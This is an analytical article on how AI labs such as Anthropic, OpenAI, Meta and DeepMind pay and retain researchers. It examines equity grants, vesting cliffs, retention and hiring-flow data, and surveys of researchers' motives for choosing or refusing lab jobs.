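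These figures make OpenAI look far more generous, but they are a poor guide to what staff gained or would lose by leaving. Anthropic's figure leaves out all its restricted stock units, because the company had not yet listed. Both companies' figures also depend on what shares were worth when granted. Nora's options would have added at most $1 million to Anthropic's costs over four years, and they are now worth about 66 times the stock's original value.

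OpenAI has also made it easier for new staff to leave with some of their shares. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company shortened its vesting cliff from twelve months to six in April 2025 and dropped it that December. Under either earlier rule, a recruit with a $6 million grant vesting monthly over four years would have received nothing if she left after five months. Without a cliff, she would keep $625,000.

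Dropping the vesting cliff makes it easier for OpenAI to hire from rivals but also easier for rivals to hire its newest staff, so a company that wanted only to keep its staff would not do it. A cliff makes an offer less attractive to recruits because the lab might dismiss them or cancel their project before their first shares vest. The risk is especially great for a recruit who gives up unvested stock at her old lab when she moves. The change probably has little effect on OpenAI's ability to keep long-serving researchers, who passed their cliffs years ago.

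OpenAI has given bonuses to existing staff as well as making counter-offers to a few individuals. The Verge reported in August 2025 that the company was giving special awards to about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of its workforce. The awards ranged from hundreds of thousands of dollars to several million, to be paid quarterly over two years. An engineer with a $2 million award would receive $250,000 a quarter and still have $1 million to come after a year. This is similar to a new equity grant, but without the risk of a fall in the share price if she took the award in cash.

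OpenAI was slower than Anthropic to help staff donate shares. Storyboard18's *OpenAI employees can finally donate equity to charity after 18-month delay* (2025) reports that the company let current and former employees donate vested equity in November 2025, about 18 months later than they had expected. The delay frustrated employees. OpenAI had held earlier donation rounds in 2021 and 2022. The units sold for about $430 in a recent tender offer and were worth about $483 at the time of the 2025 round. Because former staff could also donate, the scheme gave nobody a reason to stay.

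### Meta's offers and Anthropic's refusal to match them

The figures reported for Meta's 2025 offers are the hardest to check. In June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that Altman was exaggerating. He said that only a few people in senior roles could get such sums and that the offers combined several kinds of pay. Lucas Beyer, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Meta, denied on X that he and his colleagues had received $100 million for signing.

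Altman had a reason to make Meta look desperate, and Bosworth had a reason to play down the offers, since thousands of existing staff might ask for the same terms. Their accounts may also differ because they describe different parts of a package. Reporters could describe either of two very different packages as a $100 million offer. If Meta paid the money upfront in cash, the researcher could keep it even if she left within a year, unless her contract required repayment. If it were stock vesting evenly over four years, she would receive $25 million a year and lose the unvested stock if she left.

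At least one reported package was larger. Entrepreneur's *'We Don't Negotiate'* cites reports that Meta offered more than $200 million to a researcher who had worked at Apple. The figure may be accurate, but one exceptional offer is weak evidence of what other researchers at Meta earn.

Anthropic refused to match such offers. Dario Amodei said in mid-2025 that the company assigns each employee a level that determines their pay, and that it does not negotiate levels. He argued that someone whom Mark Zuckerberg happened to pick should not earn ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. He also said that Meta had hired fewer people from Anthropic than from other companies, "not for lack of trying", though he had an interest in presenting his staff as loyal.

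Anthropic's 2025 share prices provide a rough test of that claim. Its shares were worth $5.61 in March and $14.10 in September, so Nora's grant would have been worth between $4 million and $11 million that summer. She would have forfeited all of it by leaving, because she had not reached her one-year cliff, but an offer of $100 million would have been worth at least nine times as much. If researchers in her position turned down offers of that size, the value of their shares at the time can't explain why. They must have cared about the work or the mission, or expected the shares to rise enormously.

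The test is much less informative about people with larger grants. Rao's 14 million options would have been worth about $180 million by September 2025, so an executive with those options could have turned down $100 million for financial reasons alone. Nobody outside the companies knows how many offers Meta made to Anthropic's staff, how large they were or how much equity each recipient held.

Refusing to match offers was also easier for Anthropic than it would have been for a company with a flat share price, because its shares rose by about 150% between March and September 2025. That gave every employee with equity a large increase in pay without any negotiation, much as Oyer's theory describes. Amodei's principle will be harder to keep if Anthropic's shares stagnate while a rival's rise.

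### Google's stock units and shares in a private lab

Google pays its researchers partly in units of Alphabet stock. In 2024, $1 million of those units would have been a much safer choice for a researcher than options on $1 million of Anthropic stock, since Anthropic had only about $41 million in sales the year before.

The choice looks easy in hindsight, because Alphabet, worth about $2 trillion in late 2024, would have had to reach well over $100 trillion, more than the world's yearly economic output, to match the gain on Anthropic's options. But a researcher could have preferred those options without thinking such a gain was likely. If she had seen a 2% chance of ending up with $65 million after paying the exercise price and a 98% chance of getting nothing, the options would have been worth $1.3 million on average. Most people would want a higher average to make up for the risk, so the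 options would have appealed mainly to people who were optimistic about Anthropic or not much worried about ending up with nothing.

The listing has removed most of this difference for new recruits, who will be able to sell vested shares on the open market, as Google's staff can. Anthropic would also have to grow from a valuation of $1.5 trillion to about $100 trillion to repeat the gains of 2024, so it can no longer offer everyone it hires a small chance of an enormous fortune. Marcelo Ballve, Sacra's head of research, expects it to give equity on joining only to the most sought-after recruits.

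## What career records show about retention and movement

Anthropic's prospectus shows how much stock its employees would forfeit by leaving, but not how many have left. Career records can help estimate that number. Most come from profiles that people write about themselves on sites such as LinkedIn. Investors and data companies turn these profiles into statistics. Economists have also matched published papers to the wage records that American employers file with state governments.

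### Two-year retention

A report by the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025) found that 80% of the people Anthropic hired were still there at the end of their second year. The rate was 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire took employment dates from LinkedIn, which does not list Meta's AI staff separately, so the 64% is for the whole company.

Journalists disagree about whom these figures cover. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, wrote that Anthropic had kept 80% of the employees it hired over the previous two years. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* described people who joined between 2021 and early 2023. The original report refers to employees who joined at least two years earlier, which fits TechRepublic's account.

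The difference matters because someone who joined last month has hardly had time to leave. Suppose a lab hired 100 people two years ago, of whom 80 remain, and 300 people last month, all of whom remain. Its two-year retention rate is 80%, but it still employs 95% of everyone it hired over the last two years. Nolan's wording describes the second measure, which would overstate retention most at the fastest-growing lab.

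SignalFire's Anthropic cohort was also small, probably about 100 people, since Pasricha reported that the company had only 85 employees at the start of 2023. Two more resignations would have lowered Anthropic's retention rate to DeepMind's. Chance is a less likely explanation for the 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI had 375 employees in February 2023, and groups of about 100 and 375 people would differ by that much through luck alone only about 1% of the time.

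Retention rates also count people who lost their jobs as having left. Meta announced about 21,000 job cuts between November 2022 and March 2023, so its 64% rate is less useful than the other figures for judging how many people wanted to leave.

Anthropic's 80% retention rate over two years means that about 10.6% of recruits leave each year, if they leave at a steady pace. That is close to the yearly attrition of about 9% that SignalFire (2026) reported among engineers at 12 large technology companies, though the SignalFire figure includes engineers who have already stayed for a decade. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (2025) is a fairer comparison because it followed engineers across the industry from the date they joined. Just over 52% were still with the same employer after four years, or about 72% after two years at a steady pace. By that standard, Anthropic kept its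 early recruits somewhat better than most technology companies, and OpenAI somewhat worse.

SignalFire left the newer AI labs out of its four-year figures because they had no long-term data. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) noted that the labs' small headcounts and short histories made their retention hard to assess. SignalFire's 2026 report did not update the two-year rates, so Anthropic's 80% two-year rate describes people who joined when the company had roughly 100 employees. It now has more than 5,000.

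### Eight moves to one

SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to move the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favour. The word "likely" suggests that SignalFire compared rates, but the ratio could equally be a count of moves in each direction. A count would need adjusting for lab size, because a bigger lab has more people who can leave.

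At the end of 2023, OpenAI had 770 employees and Anthropic had 300. Suppose that 40 people moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and five moved the other way, a ratio of eight to one. That would be 5.2% of OpenAI's staff and 1.7% of Anthropic's, so an OpenAI employee would be about three times as likely to switch. With the labs' early 2023 headcounts (375 and 85), the same moves would make an OpenAI employee only 1.8 times as likely to switch.

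Hiring also affects the count, since people can only move to a lab that has vacancies. During 2023 Anthropic grew by 215 people, and OpenAI grew by 395 from February. If no one had preferred either lab, and each had recruited from the other in proportion to the other's starting size, the expected flows would be in the ratio of 375 × 215 to 85 × 395, or 2.4 moves to Anthropic for every move back. The observed ratio of eight to one is still more than three times that. These corrections use total headcount because the labs' numbers of engineers are not public, but they suggest that Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI was real and closer to two or three to one than to eight to one.

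Adjusting for team size could shrink the DeepMind figure further. If DeepMind had five times as many engineers as Anthropic, 11 moves to Anthropic for every one in the other direction would mean that DeepMind's engineers were 2.2 times as likely to switch. If it had 11 times as many, engineers at the two labs would be equally likely to do so. SignalFire acknowledged that DeepMind's larger, longer-serving team explained some of the imbalance.

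Moves between rival labs are a limited part of recruitment. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software engineers, ranked the companies the labs hire from. Anthropic's main sources were Google (often DeepMind), Meta, Stripe, Microsoft, Amazon and the data company Databricks. OpenAI's list was similar, and neither lab appeared on the other's. Even a lab that won nearly every contest for staff with its closest rival could still depend mainly on its appeal to staff at Google and Meta for its hiring.

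### Hires for every departure

Zeki, the British data company that traced where DeepMind's leavers went, has counted more recent moves. Nolan reports that it used public information compiled in August 2026 to track 20,900 people at ten companies, including research scientists, research engineers, machine-learning engineers, applied scientists and members of technical staff. Zeki excluded managers, executives, interns and people in customer-facing or non-technical jobs, so its group is much closer than SignalFire's to the people the labs compete for. However, Zeki sells this kind of information, and Zeki Data (2025) advertised its dataset as the most accurate of its kind ever created. Nolan warns that relying on public information may lead to an undercount.

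In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 of these people for every one who left. The ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026.

The ratio of arrivals to departures depends heavily on growth. Two labs might each start the year with 1,000 researchers and lose 100 of them. If one hires 150 people and the other 1,100, their ratios are 1.5 and 11, although both kept 90% of their original researchers. Walker (2025), in *Startup Hiring vs Departures by Industry in H1 2021 and 2025*, found that financial technology start-ups hired 4.2 people for every departure in the first half of 2021, during a hiring boom. By 2025, start-ups in many industries were shrinking.

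Growth can be removed with some algebra. Let a lab start the year with N people, lose D of them and hire R people for each departure. Its headcount grows by RD − D, or (R − 1)D. If its growth rate is g, this increase also equals gN, so

D / N = g / (R − 1)

Zeki estimated that research and engineering staff grew by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind. Anthropic's departures were about 7% of its headcount at the start of the year (1.52 divided by 21).

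Dividing departures by opening headcount is misleading for a lab that more than doubles in a year, because people hired during the year can also leave before it ends. Average headcount accounts for them. If Anthropic starts with 100 people and ends with 252, its average headcount is about 176, and the departure rate falls to about 4%.

| Lab | Yearly growth | Hires per departure | Departures as a share of opening headcount | Departures as a share of average headcount |
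|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 22 | 7% | 4% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 5.7 | 21% | 14% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | about 2 | 27% | 24% |

Anthropic still loses the smallest share of its staff, but its lead is smaller on this measure than on the ratios. Its ratio is 11 times DeepMind's, while DeepMind's departure rate is about four times Anthropic's on opening headcount and six times on average headcount. The departure rates of OpenAI and DeepMind are also much closer than their ratios of 5.7 and 2.

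These estimates are only illustrative because they combine figures from different periods. The growth rates are yearly averages since 2022. The ratios for Anthropic and OpenAI cover 2025, and DeepMind's covers the third quarter of 2026, which was about half over when Zeki compiled its data.

The mismatch affects the DeepMind estimate most. If DeepMind's growth had slowed to 10% by 2026, a ratio of 2 would imply that 10% of its staff left in a year, not 27%. If its typical ratio since 2022 was 4, growth of 27% would imply that 9% left. DeepMind's departure rate could therefore have been lower than OpenAI's. The Anthropic estimate is more robust because, with a ratio of 22, any growth rate between 100% and 200% implies that 5% to 10% of the opening headcount left.

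SignalFire's ratios, published in August 2025, show a much smaller gap between Anthropic and its rivals than Zeki's do, though the ranking is the same. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war*, Anthropic was hiring 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, compared with 2.18 at OpenAI, 2.07 at Meta and 1.17 at Google.

SignalFire's ratio of 2.68 engineers hired for each one lost at Anthropic is hard to reconcile with its own finding that the company keeps 80% of its recruits for two years. Anthropic's total headcount more than doubled between the end of 2024 and September 2025. If its engineering staff only doubled in a year, a ratio of 2.68 would mean that departures equalled about 60% of the opening headcount. One possible cause is that SignalFire identified engineers by standard titles and left out ambiguous ones, while Anthropic calls both its researchers and its engineers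 members of technical staff. Zeki's count included that title, so its ratio of 22 is probably the better guide to Anthropic. The gap between the two ratios shows how much they depend on the definition used.

### DeepMind's position in more detail

In 2022–23 DeepMind made 49% of all hires of researchers and advanced engineers across Europe, Africa and the Middle East. By 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Nolan reports that this was the steepest fall for any major lab in any region, and that Mistral AI and Anthropic gained most from it. Zeki estimated that hiring across the sector had grown by 23% a year since 2022. If that rate held in this region for three years, total hires rose by 86% and DeepMind's own fell by about 29%, so most of its lost share would be due to rivals hiring more.

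Over the past year, DeepMind probably gained specialists in large language models and systems that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images, although Zeki described a net loss of this expertise. These specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined, but DeepMind was hiring about two people for each one who left. About 31 specialists therefore joined for every 19 who left, though they probably became a smaller share of the staff.

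The finding that a quarter of the people who left DeepMind went to Anthropic calls for the same caution as the eight-to-one flow. Anthropic was expanding its research staff faster than the other labs for which Zeki gave growth rates, so it had unusually many vacancies. Its share would show that Anthropic especially attracted DeepMind's staff only if it exceeded Anthropic's share of all hiring at the time.

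### From universities to companies

Wage records avoid the weaknesses of self-written profiles. In *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*, Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026) matched people who had published academic papers to US Census Bureau employment data and followed 42,000 AI researchers from 2001 to 2021. They counted anyone who published most often in AI or a related field, such as computer vision, as an AI researcher. They matched 63% of author-paper pairs, and this rate stayed stable, so better matching is unlikely to explain the trends they found.

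The share of these researchers working outside universities rose from 48% in 2001 to 68% in 2019. In 2015 dollars, the best-paid 1% in industry earned $595,000 in 2001 and $1.94 million in 2021, while the best-paid 1% in universities earned $301,000 and $392,000. The gap grew about fivefold, from $294,000 to $1.5 million a year.

The share of academic AI researchers who moved to industry each year grew from 2.2% to 3.4% through the 2010s and into the early 2020s, as the pay gap between academia and industry widened. About 70% of those who moved stayed in industry over the next five years.

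Akcigit and colleagues also compared researchers who left for industry with similar ones who moved between universities. Comparing only people who changed jobs removes some of the difference between researchers who tend to move and those who tend to stay. Three years after the move, those who had gone to industry earned 63% more than those who had stayed in universities, after adjusting for the pay gap before the move. Among scientists in all fields, the premium was 23%. Those who went to industry also published 64% fewer papers and obtained over six times as many patents.

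The premium fits Stern's finding that scientists want more money to work where they cannot publish freely, but it cannot measure how much more, because company jobs differ from university posts in many other ways, including computing power. After 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models, the yearly rate at which researchers under 40 left for large, long-established companies rose from 2.6% to 3.8%. The rate for other companies stayed at 2.6%. The large companies offered higher pay, more data and far more chips, any of which could explain their appeal.

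The wage records include income from exercised options and vested shares but leave out unexercised options and gains on shares after vesting. Nora, the hypothetical Anthropic employee with a grant from 2024, would seem to earn little more than her salary until she exercised her options. The records also end in 2021, before ChatGPT and the bidding that followed, and they do not name employers. They show that rising pay and departures went together for a large group of researchers over two decades, which makes it likely that money matters to many of them, but they cannot show why a researcher would choose Anthropic over OpenAI.

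### Changes among the leading employers

Li and colleagues found that AI hiring had become more concentrated, and also asked whether the same companies stayed on top. They used about 535 million employment records from the data company Revelio Labs and linked two companies whenever someone moved from one to the other. They then scored each company with PageRank, which gives a high score to a company that hires from other high-scoring companies, and called the top tenth the core.

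On average, 72.6% of the American companies in the AI core were still in it a year later, compared with 90.5% in the network of other job moves. In Europe the figures were 66.9% and 91.0%. If every American company had the same chance of staying each year, only 38% would remain in the AI core for three years without a break, compared with 74% in the other network. This calculation exaggerates turnover at the top, because companies near the threshold drop in and out while companies such as Amazon and Alphabet stay. Even so, a strong position in the market for AI staff has been less durable than one in the wider labour market. DeepMind's falling share of European hires fits that pattern.

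Companies with a strong position also tended to be worth more. A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's score went with an enterprise value (roughly, its shares plus its debts minus its cash) about 2.3% higher the following year, after allowing for its workforce, assets and cash. Li and colleagues also matched companies that climbed sharply in the ranking with similar ones that did not. The climbers' value rose by about 10% more, with a margin of error from almost nothing to about 20%. Their revenue grew too, but the evidence of higher profit was weak.

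Hiring well-connected people might make a company more valuable because they bring knowledge with them. Li and colleagues accept another possible explanation, that better business prospects could attract both researchers and investors.

The study covers only listed companies from 2010 to 2022, so it excludes OpenAI and Anthropic and includes DeepMind only as part of Alphabet. It also counts only moves out of AI jobs, so it omits people who left ordinary software work for an AI lab, as many of Anthropic's engineers did.

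### What the records leave out

Career profiles miss departures more easily than arrivals. People tend to announce a new job, but someone who resigns to rest or to secretly start a company may not update their profile for months. A DeepMind researcher on garden leave may still list DeepMind as their employer. These delays make retention look better than it is, especially in recent periods. Li and colleagues had records up to 2024 but ended their analysis at 2022, partly because coverage of later moves was worse. SignalFire and Zeki both relied on moves from the year or two before they published.

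A few missing departures distort the ratio of hires to departures most when departures are rare. If a lab hires 220 people and ten profiles show a departure, the measured ratio is 22. If five more people have left without updating their profiles, the true ratio is below 15.

The Pragmatic Engineer found that DeepMind recruited more people from elsewhere in Google than from any other source. Counting these transfers as hires would raise DeepMind's ratio even though the people transferring had not chosen it over a rival. Acquisitions have a similar effect, and OpenAI's sources of recruits include Statsig, which it acquired.

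All these measures give each person the same weight. If DeepMind lost ten people who know how to run its largest training jobs and hired 20 new graduates, its ratio of hires to departures would still be two to one. None of the datasets identifies safety researchers either, so a high overall retention rate is no evidence that a lab has kept them. If a lab with 3,000 technical staff lost 210 of them in a year, its departure rate would be 7%. If half of a 30-person safety team then resigned, the rate would rise only to 7.5%.

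Career records do not include people's reasons for leaving or staying, so a dismissal, a family move and a protest over safety look alike. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic was worth $183 billion in December 2025, and the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* put its value at $965 billion about six months later. Belief in the mission and unvested shares would both have given employees reason to stay through that rise, and career records do not distinguish between the two.

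Anthropic's shares had begun rising well before then, more than doubling between March and September 2025, the year of its 22 to 1 ratio. SignalFire's cohort is somewhat better evidence that the mission keeps people, because its members had completed two years by about spring 2025, before the largest gains. But investors were already paying more than four times the average exercise price of the options that staff received in 2024, so the early recruits also had a financial reason to stay.

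Success with customers may also explain why researchers stay at a lab. Michael Shamos, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Mint that the competition for staff is partly cyclical, because people want to work for whichever lab has the most admired model. In 2025 Anthropic had popular coding models, rising shares and a well-known commitment to safety, all of which would predict high retention.

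Comparing employees by the date they joined does not fully separate equity from mission as reasons to stay. Anthropic employees who joined in March 2025 typically have more to lose by leaving than those who joined that September, while the mission is the same for both. If the March recruits left less often after the same length of service, equity could be the reason, but the September recruits may also have been more interested in money from the start. A sharp fall in the share price would be more informative, since it would cut what people forfeit by leaving without changing who had joined. Even then, if the price fell because a rival had built a better model, some researchers might leave to work on that model.

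## What researchers and employers say about motives

Career records show where researchers went but not why. Researchers have given their reasons in surveys, and the labs' leaders, recruiters and former staff have offered their own explanations. Most of these explanations require no sacrifice from the people who give them, and the reason a person gives for taking a job can depend on who is listening.

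### What AI researchers want from a job

For *Career Preferences of AI Talent* (2020), Aiken, Dunham and Zwetsloot of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) emailed a survey to 2,325 people who had recently earned AI doctorates at leading American universities. Between November 2019 and January 2020, 254 of them (11%) completed it, rating how important various features were in making a job attractive.

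Between 64% and 70% of respondents called each of four features extremely important: opportunities for growth, colleagues and professional culture, the ability to pursue their own research interests, and interesting technical challenges. About half said the same of salary, location and having a positive social impact. Access to computing power and data ranked near the bottom. Aiken and colleagues did not ask about freedom to publish.

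University staff made up 54% of the respondents but only about 34% of such graduates, according to earlier CSET research. This probably matters less than it seems. If 40% of academics and 65% of people in industry considered salary extremely important, the overall figure would be about 50% with the survey's mix, compared with about 56% with the true mix.

The low rating for computing power is probably out of date, because the survey ended before OpenAI released GPT-3 and the cost of training leading models rose sharply. Axios reports that top researchers now say they care deeply about computing power, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to follow their preferred technical approach.

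Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about openness in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). In autumn 2019 they contacted 3,030 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17%) answered at least part of the survey. Of those who considered the question, 84% thought researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% thought they must always share the trained model. These views about how the field should behave do not show how much pay anyone would give up to publish.

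Zhang and colleagues also asked how much respondents trusted various organisations to shape AI in the public interest. Respondents trusted Facebook, now Meta, less than any other American technology company on the list. If researchers still felt that way in 2025, the theory of compensating differentials would predict that Meta had to pay more than its rivals, as it reportedly did. But Meta was also trying to catch up quickly, which would have raised its offers even if researchers had trusted it.

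### Defence work and threats to resign

Attitudes to military contracts help show whether people care what their work is for. Aiken, Kagan and Page (2020), in *"Cool Projects" or "Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine?"*, asked AI professionals at American companies how they felt about projects funded by the Department of Defense. About 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative. A second survey, which CSET later compared with this one, found most technology workers willing to do such work.

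Only 160 of about 4,000 people replied to the survey by Aiken and colleagues. They suspected that the mention of defence might be putting people off, so they removed it from some of the invitations, but the response rate hardly changed. They still warned that people who did not reply might hold different views from those who did.

Their survey included an experiment in which each person read about just one of five invented contracts, so nobody could adjust one answer to look consistent with another. Of the 21 people who read about predicting extreme weather for American disaster relief, 86% were willing to work on it. Of the 19 who read about augmented-reality headsets for American soldiers in battle, 42% were willing. The groups were tiny and the contracts were hypothetical, but the gap is good evidence that a project's purpose affects people's willingness to join it.

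The wording of a question can change which motives people mention, since a good reason for somebody to take a job is not always one that would persuade the person answering. When Aiken and colleagues asked for the most convincing reason to work on a defence project, about 65% wrote something about doing good and 40% mentioned research or funding. When they offered a list and asked which benefits were most *personally* compelling, people chose interesting problems most often, and just under half chose civic duty.

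Zhang and colleagues asked what people would do if their employer decided to build lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human control. About 31% said they would resign or threaten to. That figure combines resigning, which could cost a researcher millions, with threatening to resign, which might cost her nothing. Most of the people contacted did not respond, so the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from about 5%, if no nonrespondents would have resigned or threatened to, to about 88%, if all of them would have.

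In 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to identify objects in images, but only several resigned. The comparison is rough because Maven was not an autonomous weapon, and Google then decided not to renew the contract, which gave its other critics less reason to leave.

### Students who applied anyway

A newer survey, *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), compares the stated values of 129 computer science students and recent graduates in Canada and the United States with their job applications. The researchers recruited through university departments and Reddit, so there is no meaningful response rate. The table shows their results alongside those for the AI doctoral graduates.

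| Feature of a job | AI doctoral graduates, 2019–20 | Computer science students, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | About half called it extremely important | First of six (average rank 2.31) |
| Colleagues and culture | One of the four highest-rated features | Fifth (4.09) |
| Computing power and data | Near the bottom | No question |
| Freedom to publish | No question | No question |
| Social effect | About half called it extremely important | Last of six (5.01) |

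The students had to rank the features, while the doctoral graduates could rate every feature as important. The students also ranked "ethical concerns", which suggests avoiding harm, whereas the graduates rated the chance to do good. Many of the students were worried about finding any job at all, so their ranking is weak evidence of what matters to a researcher choosing between several labs.

Abdalla and colleagues first asked people which companies they had applied to, and only then raised ethical issues. About 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. If someone had applied to a company linked to a concern they had expressed, the researchers gave them examples of the company's conduct and asked whether this changed anything. Only 55% said they were now less likely to apply. Some of the others replied that salary and prestige mattered more, that every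 large company did the same, or that somebody else would take the job.

The students also thought they cared more than their peers did. About 22% were strongly concerned about working for a company that violates people's privacy, but they estimated that only 1% of the field felt as strongly. They may have underestimated other people or exaggerated their own concern.

The doctoral graduates showed a milder version of the same gap. They gave social impact less weight when explaining how they had chosen their first job than when describing an attractive one. They rated non-profit jobs highest for social impact, but only 34% were likely to consider working for a non-profit, compared with 68% for a large company. Some motives had little to do with pay or purpose, such as immigration, which 44% of the international graduates who worked in the United States had considered when choosing their first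 job.

None of these surveys reported separate results for staff at frontier labs. Public information about those employees' motives comes mainly from their employers and from reporters.

### Amodei's explanation for the refused offers

Dario Amodei gave two reasons in July 2025 for not matching Meta's offers to Anthropic's staff. He said the company's fixed pay levels were based on a principle of fairness and that people were there "because they truly believe in the mission", according to a podcast transcript from The Singju Post (2025). He had announced the policy to the whole company on Slack, and he described the episode as a unifying moment.

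The fairness policy also saves money. If Meta offered ten of a lab's 500 researchers an extra $10 million a year each, matching those offers would cost $100 million a year, but giving all 500 the same rise would cost $5 billion. A strict rule against negotiation gives staff less reason to look for outside offers. Amodei may sincerely believe in equal treatment, but a chief executive who cared only about costs might have chosen the same policy.

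Amodei's evidence about the mission came partly from talking to people who had turned Meta down, some of whom would not speak to Mark Zuckerberg. Those who accepted had left, so he was less likely to hear their reasons. An employee also has little to gain by telling her chief executive that she stayed for her unvested shares. He said in the same interview that Anthropic's revenue had grown from $1 billion to more than $4 billion in the first half of the year. Staff who knew this had good reason to expect their shares to rise in value.

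Sam Altman said that none of OpenAI's "best people" had accepted Meta's offers. Burleigh (2025) pointed out in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million* that at least seven OpenAI employees had already left. Altman's claim is almost impossible to disprove, because he can decide after each departure whether the person was one of the best.

Both men were also recruiting. A lab that describes its staff as believers in its mission attracts more believers and makes its current staff less likely to admit to other motives. Anthropic's careers page mentions the mission six times in its overview of the interview process, so new employees learn the approved reason for working there before they start.

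### The worry about new recruits

Amodei also argued that Meta's money would attract people who were less enthusiastic about its goals. Axios reported in the summer of 2026, citing one unnamed source, that he had the same worry about Anthropic's own recruits. Anthropic had not commented publicly, according to Eastern Eye. The source chose what to pass on, and outsiders cannot tell whether Amodei mentioned the problem once or was planning to change how the company hired. In an interview that Fortune covered, he sounded confident that everyone at Anthropic trusted that their colleagues were there for the right reason.

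Anthropic's interviews suggest that it takes the problem seriously. Axios' *Scoop* reported that every candidate has a culture interview with an employee the company has nominated for the task. One applicant remembered being asked how they would feel if Anthropic abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero. Others remembered a more general question about giving up revenue for safety, perhaps because interviewers do not follow a full script. Candidates also had to describe a moral dilemma they had faced.

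Two former employees said that the hiring process did not include the question about money in their time, though candidates had mentioned it online in 2025. Anthropic has held the culture interview since its founding. It therefore seems to have added the question as its shares became more valuable, when it would have most reason to ask.

Candidates can easily answer the question dishonestly. One person wrote on Blind, an anonymous site for discussing workplaces, that they had told an interviewer they would be unhappy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer had not seemed to like the answer. Other candidates can read the post and avoid saying the same thing. Fore (2026) reported in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that candidates also pay for interview coaching, in some cases more than $4,000.

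Suppose half of the candidates care about the mission. If 90% of them pass the interview and 60% of the others do, then 60% of those who pass will care about the mission. Once everyone knows the expected answer, perhaps 85% of the others will pass, and the share falls to 51%. The interview would then do almost nothing to select committed people and might reject a few honest candidates. Candidates could still learn from it that the company may one day put safety ahead of the share price, and some might withdraw as a result.

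Critics mocked the idea that Anthropic should be surprised that money attracts people. Gergely Orosz, an engineer who writes about the industry, pointed out that the company reportedly pays more than any other AI lab, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries*. Fore found advertised base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for senior software engineers, before any equity. Another developer argued that nobody can test a person's conviction while the pay is so high.

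The second criticism is stronger because high pay means that joining Anthropic is no longer evidence of caring about its mission, even though the company can still employ people who do. Anthropic could offer smaller grants to discourage people who come for the money, but it would risk losing talented applicants to rivals.

The same difficulty applies to the company's own motives. Axios noted that Anthropic had refused to give the US military unrestricted use of its models and had limited access to Mythos, its model with the strongest hacking abilities. Anthropic lost government contracts over the refusal, but its Claude app then rose to the top of the American app charts. The gain in customers makes the refusal weaker evidence of principle than if it had only lost the company business.

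Hayden Field argues in The Verge's *Money no longer matters to AI's top talent* that ideology and mission now motivate these people more than pay, because they don't desperately need more money. That is plausible for someone who has already sold millions of dollars of stock, but Tara Shulman, a financial adviser, told Axios that engineers with a lot of equity very often ask what would happen if their good fortune ended. Some researchers also expect AI to automate much of their work and want to earn as much as possible first. A recruiter attributed the constant moves partly to money and partly to "some ego about changing the world". Someone with that ambition may want to be at whichever lab is ahead, regardless of its mission.

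### People who turned the labs down

Some people decline to work at the labs because of the labs' effect on the rest of society. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier and Bharat Chandar (2026), who work at the University of Texas and Stanford, describe colleagues leaving universities for the companies. They argue that AI expertise is gathering in a "Silicon Tower", and that society could lose the knowledge it needs to govern what the labs build.

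Lab researchers use models that are months ahead of those available to the public. At OpenAI, according to the essay, AI agents do the equivalent of 3.1 days of work for each day the median researcher works. For most researchers, this access is a reason to join. Frazier and Chandar see it as a reason for some experts to stay outside, because otherwise only the companies would understand the technology well. Academics may also stay outside because they value their independence and freedom to publish.

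Other people refuse to work at AI labs because they think advanced AI could cause human extinction. In their view, a lab's main product is research that brings dangerous systems closer, and no lab is on course to make those systems safe, so even a careful employee adds to the danger. Opponents reply that the labs will build the systems anyway, and that nobody will align them if everyone who cares about alignment stays away. Two people with the same fear can therefore make opposite choices, and a survey that measured only how much they cared about social impact would not distinguish them.

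People who publicly explain why they refused a job are also a selected group. Someone who declined because she disliked San Francisco is unlikely to write about it. Refusals can also be temporary. Andrew Tulloch turned down Meta, then later joined it.

### Choices that cost money

Turning down an offer is stronger evidence of a researcher's motives than any of these statements, provided that the offer was worth more even after subtracting the unvested shares the researcher would lose by leaving. It is stronger evidence that the mission mattered if the rival also offered similar research and at least as many chips.

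Giving equity away shows that a person does not want all the money for herself, but a donor to AI safety groups might care a great deal about safety and have no particular loyalty to her employer. The amount a donor keeps also matters, because someone who gives away half of $4 million will notice the loss more than a founder who gives away 80% of $20 billion and keeps $4 billion.

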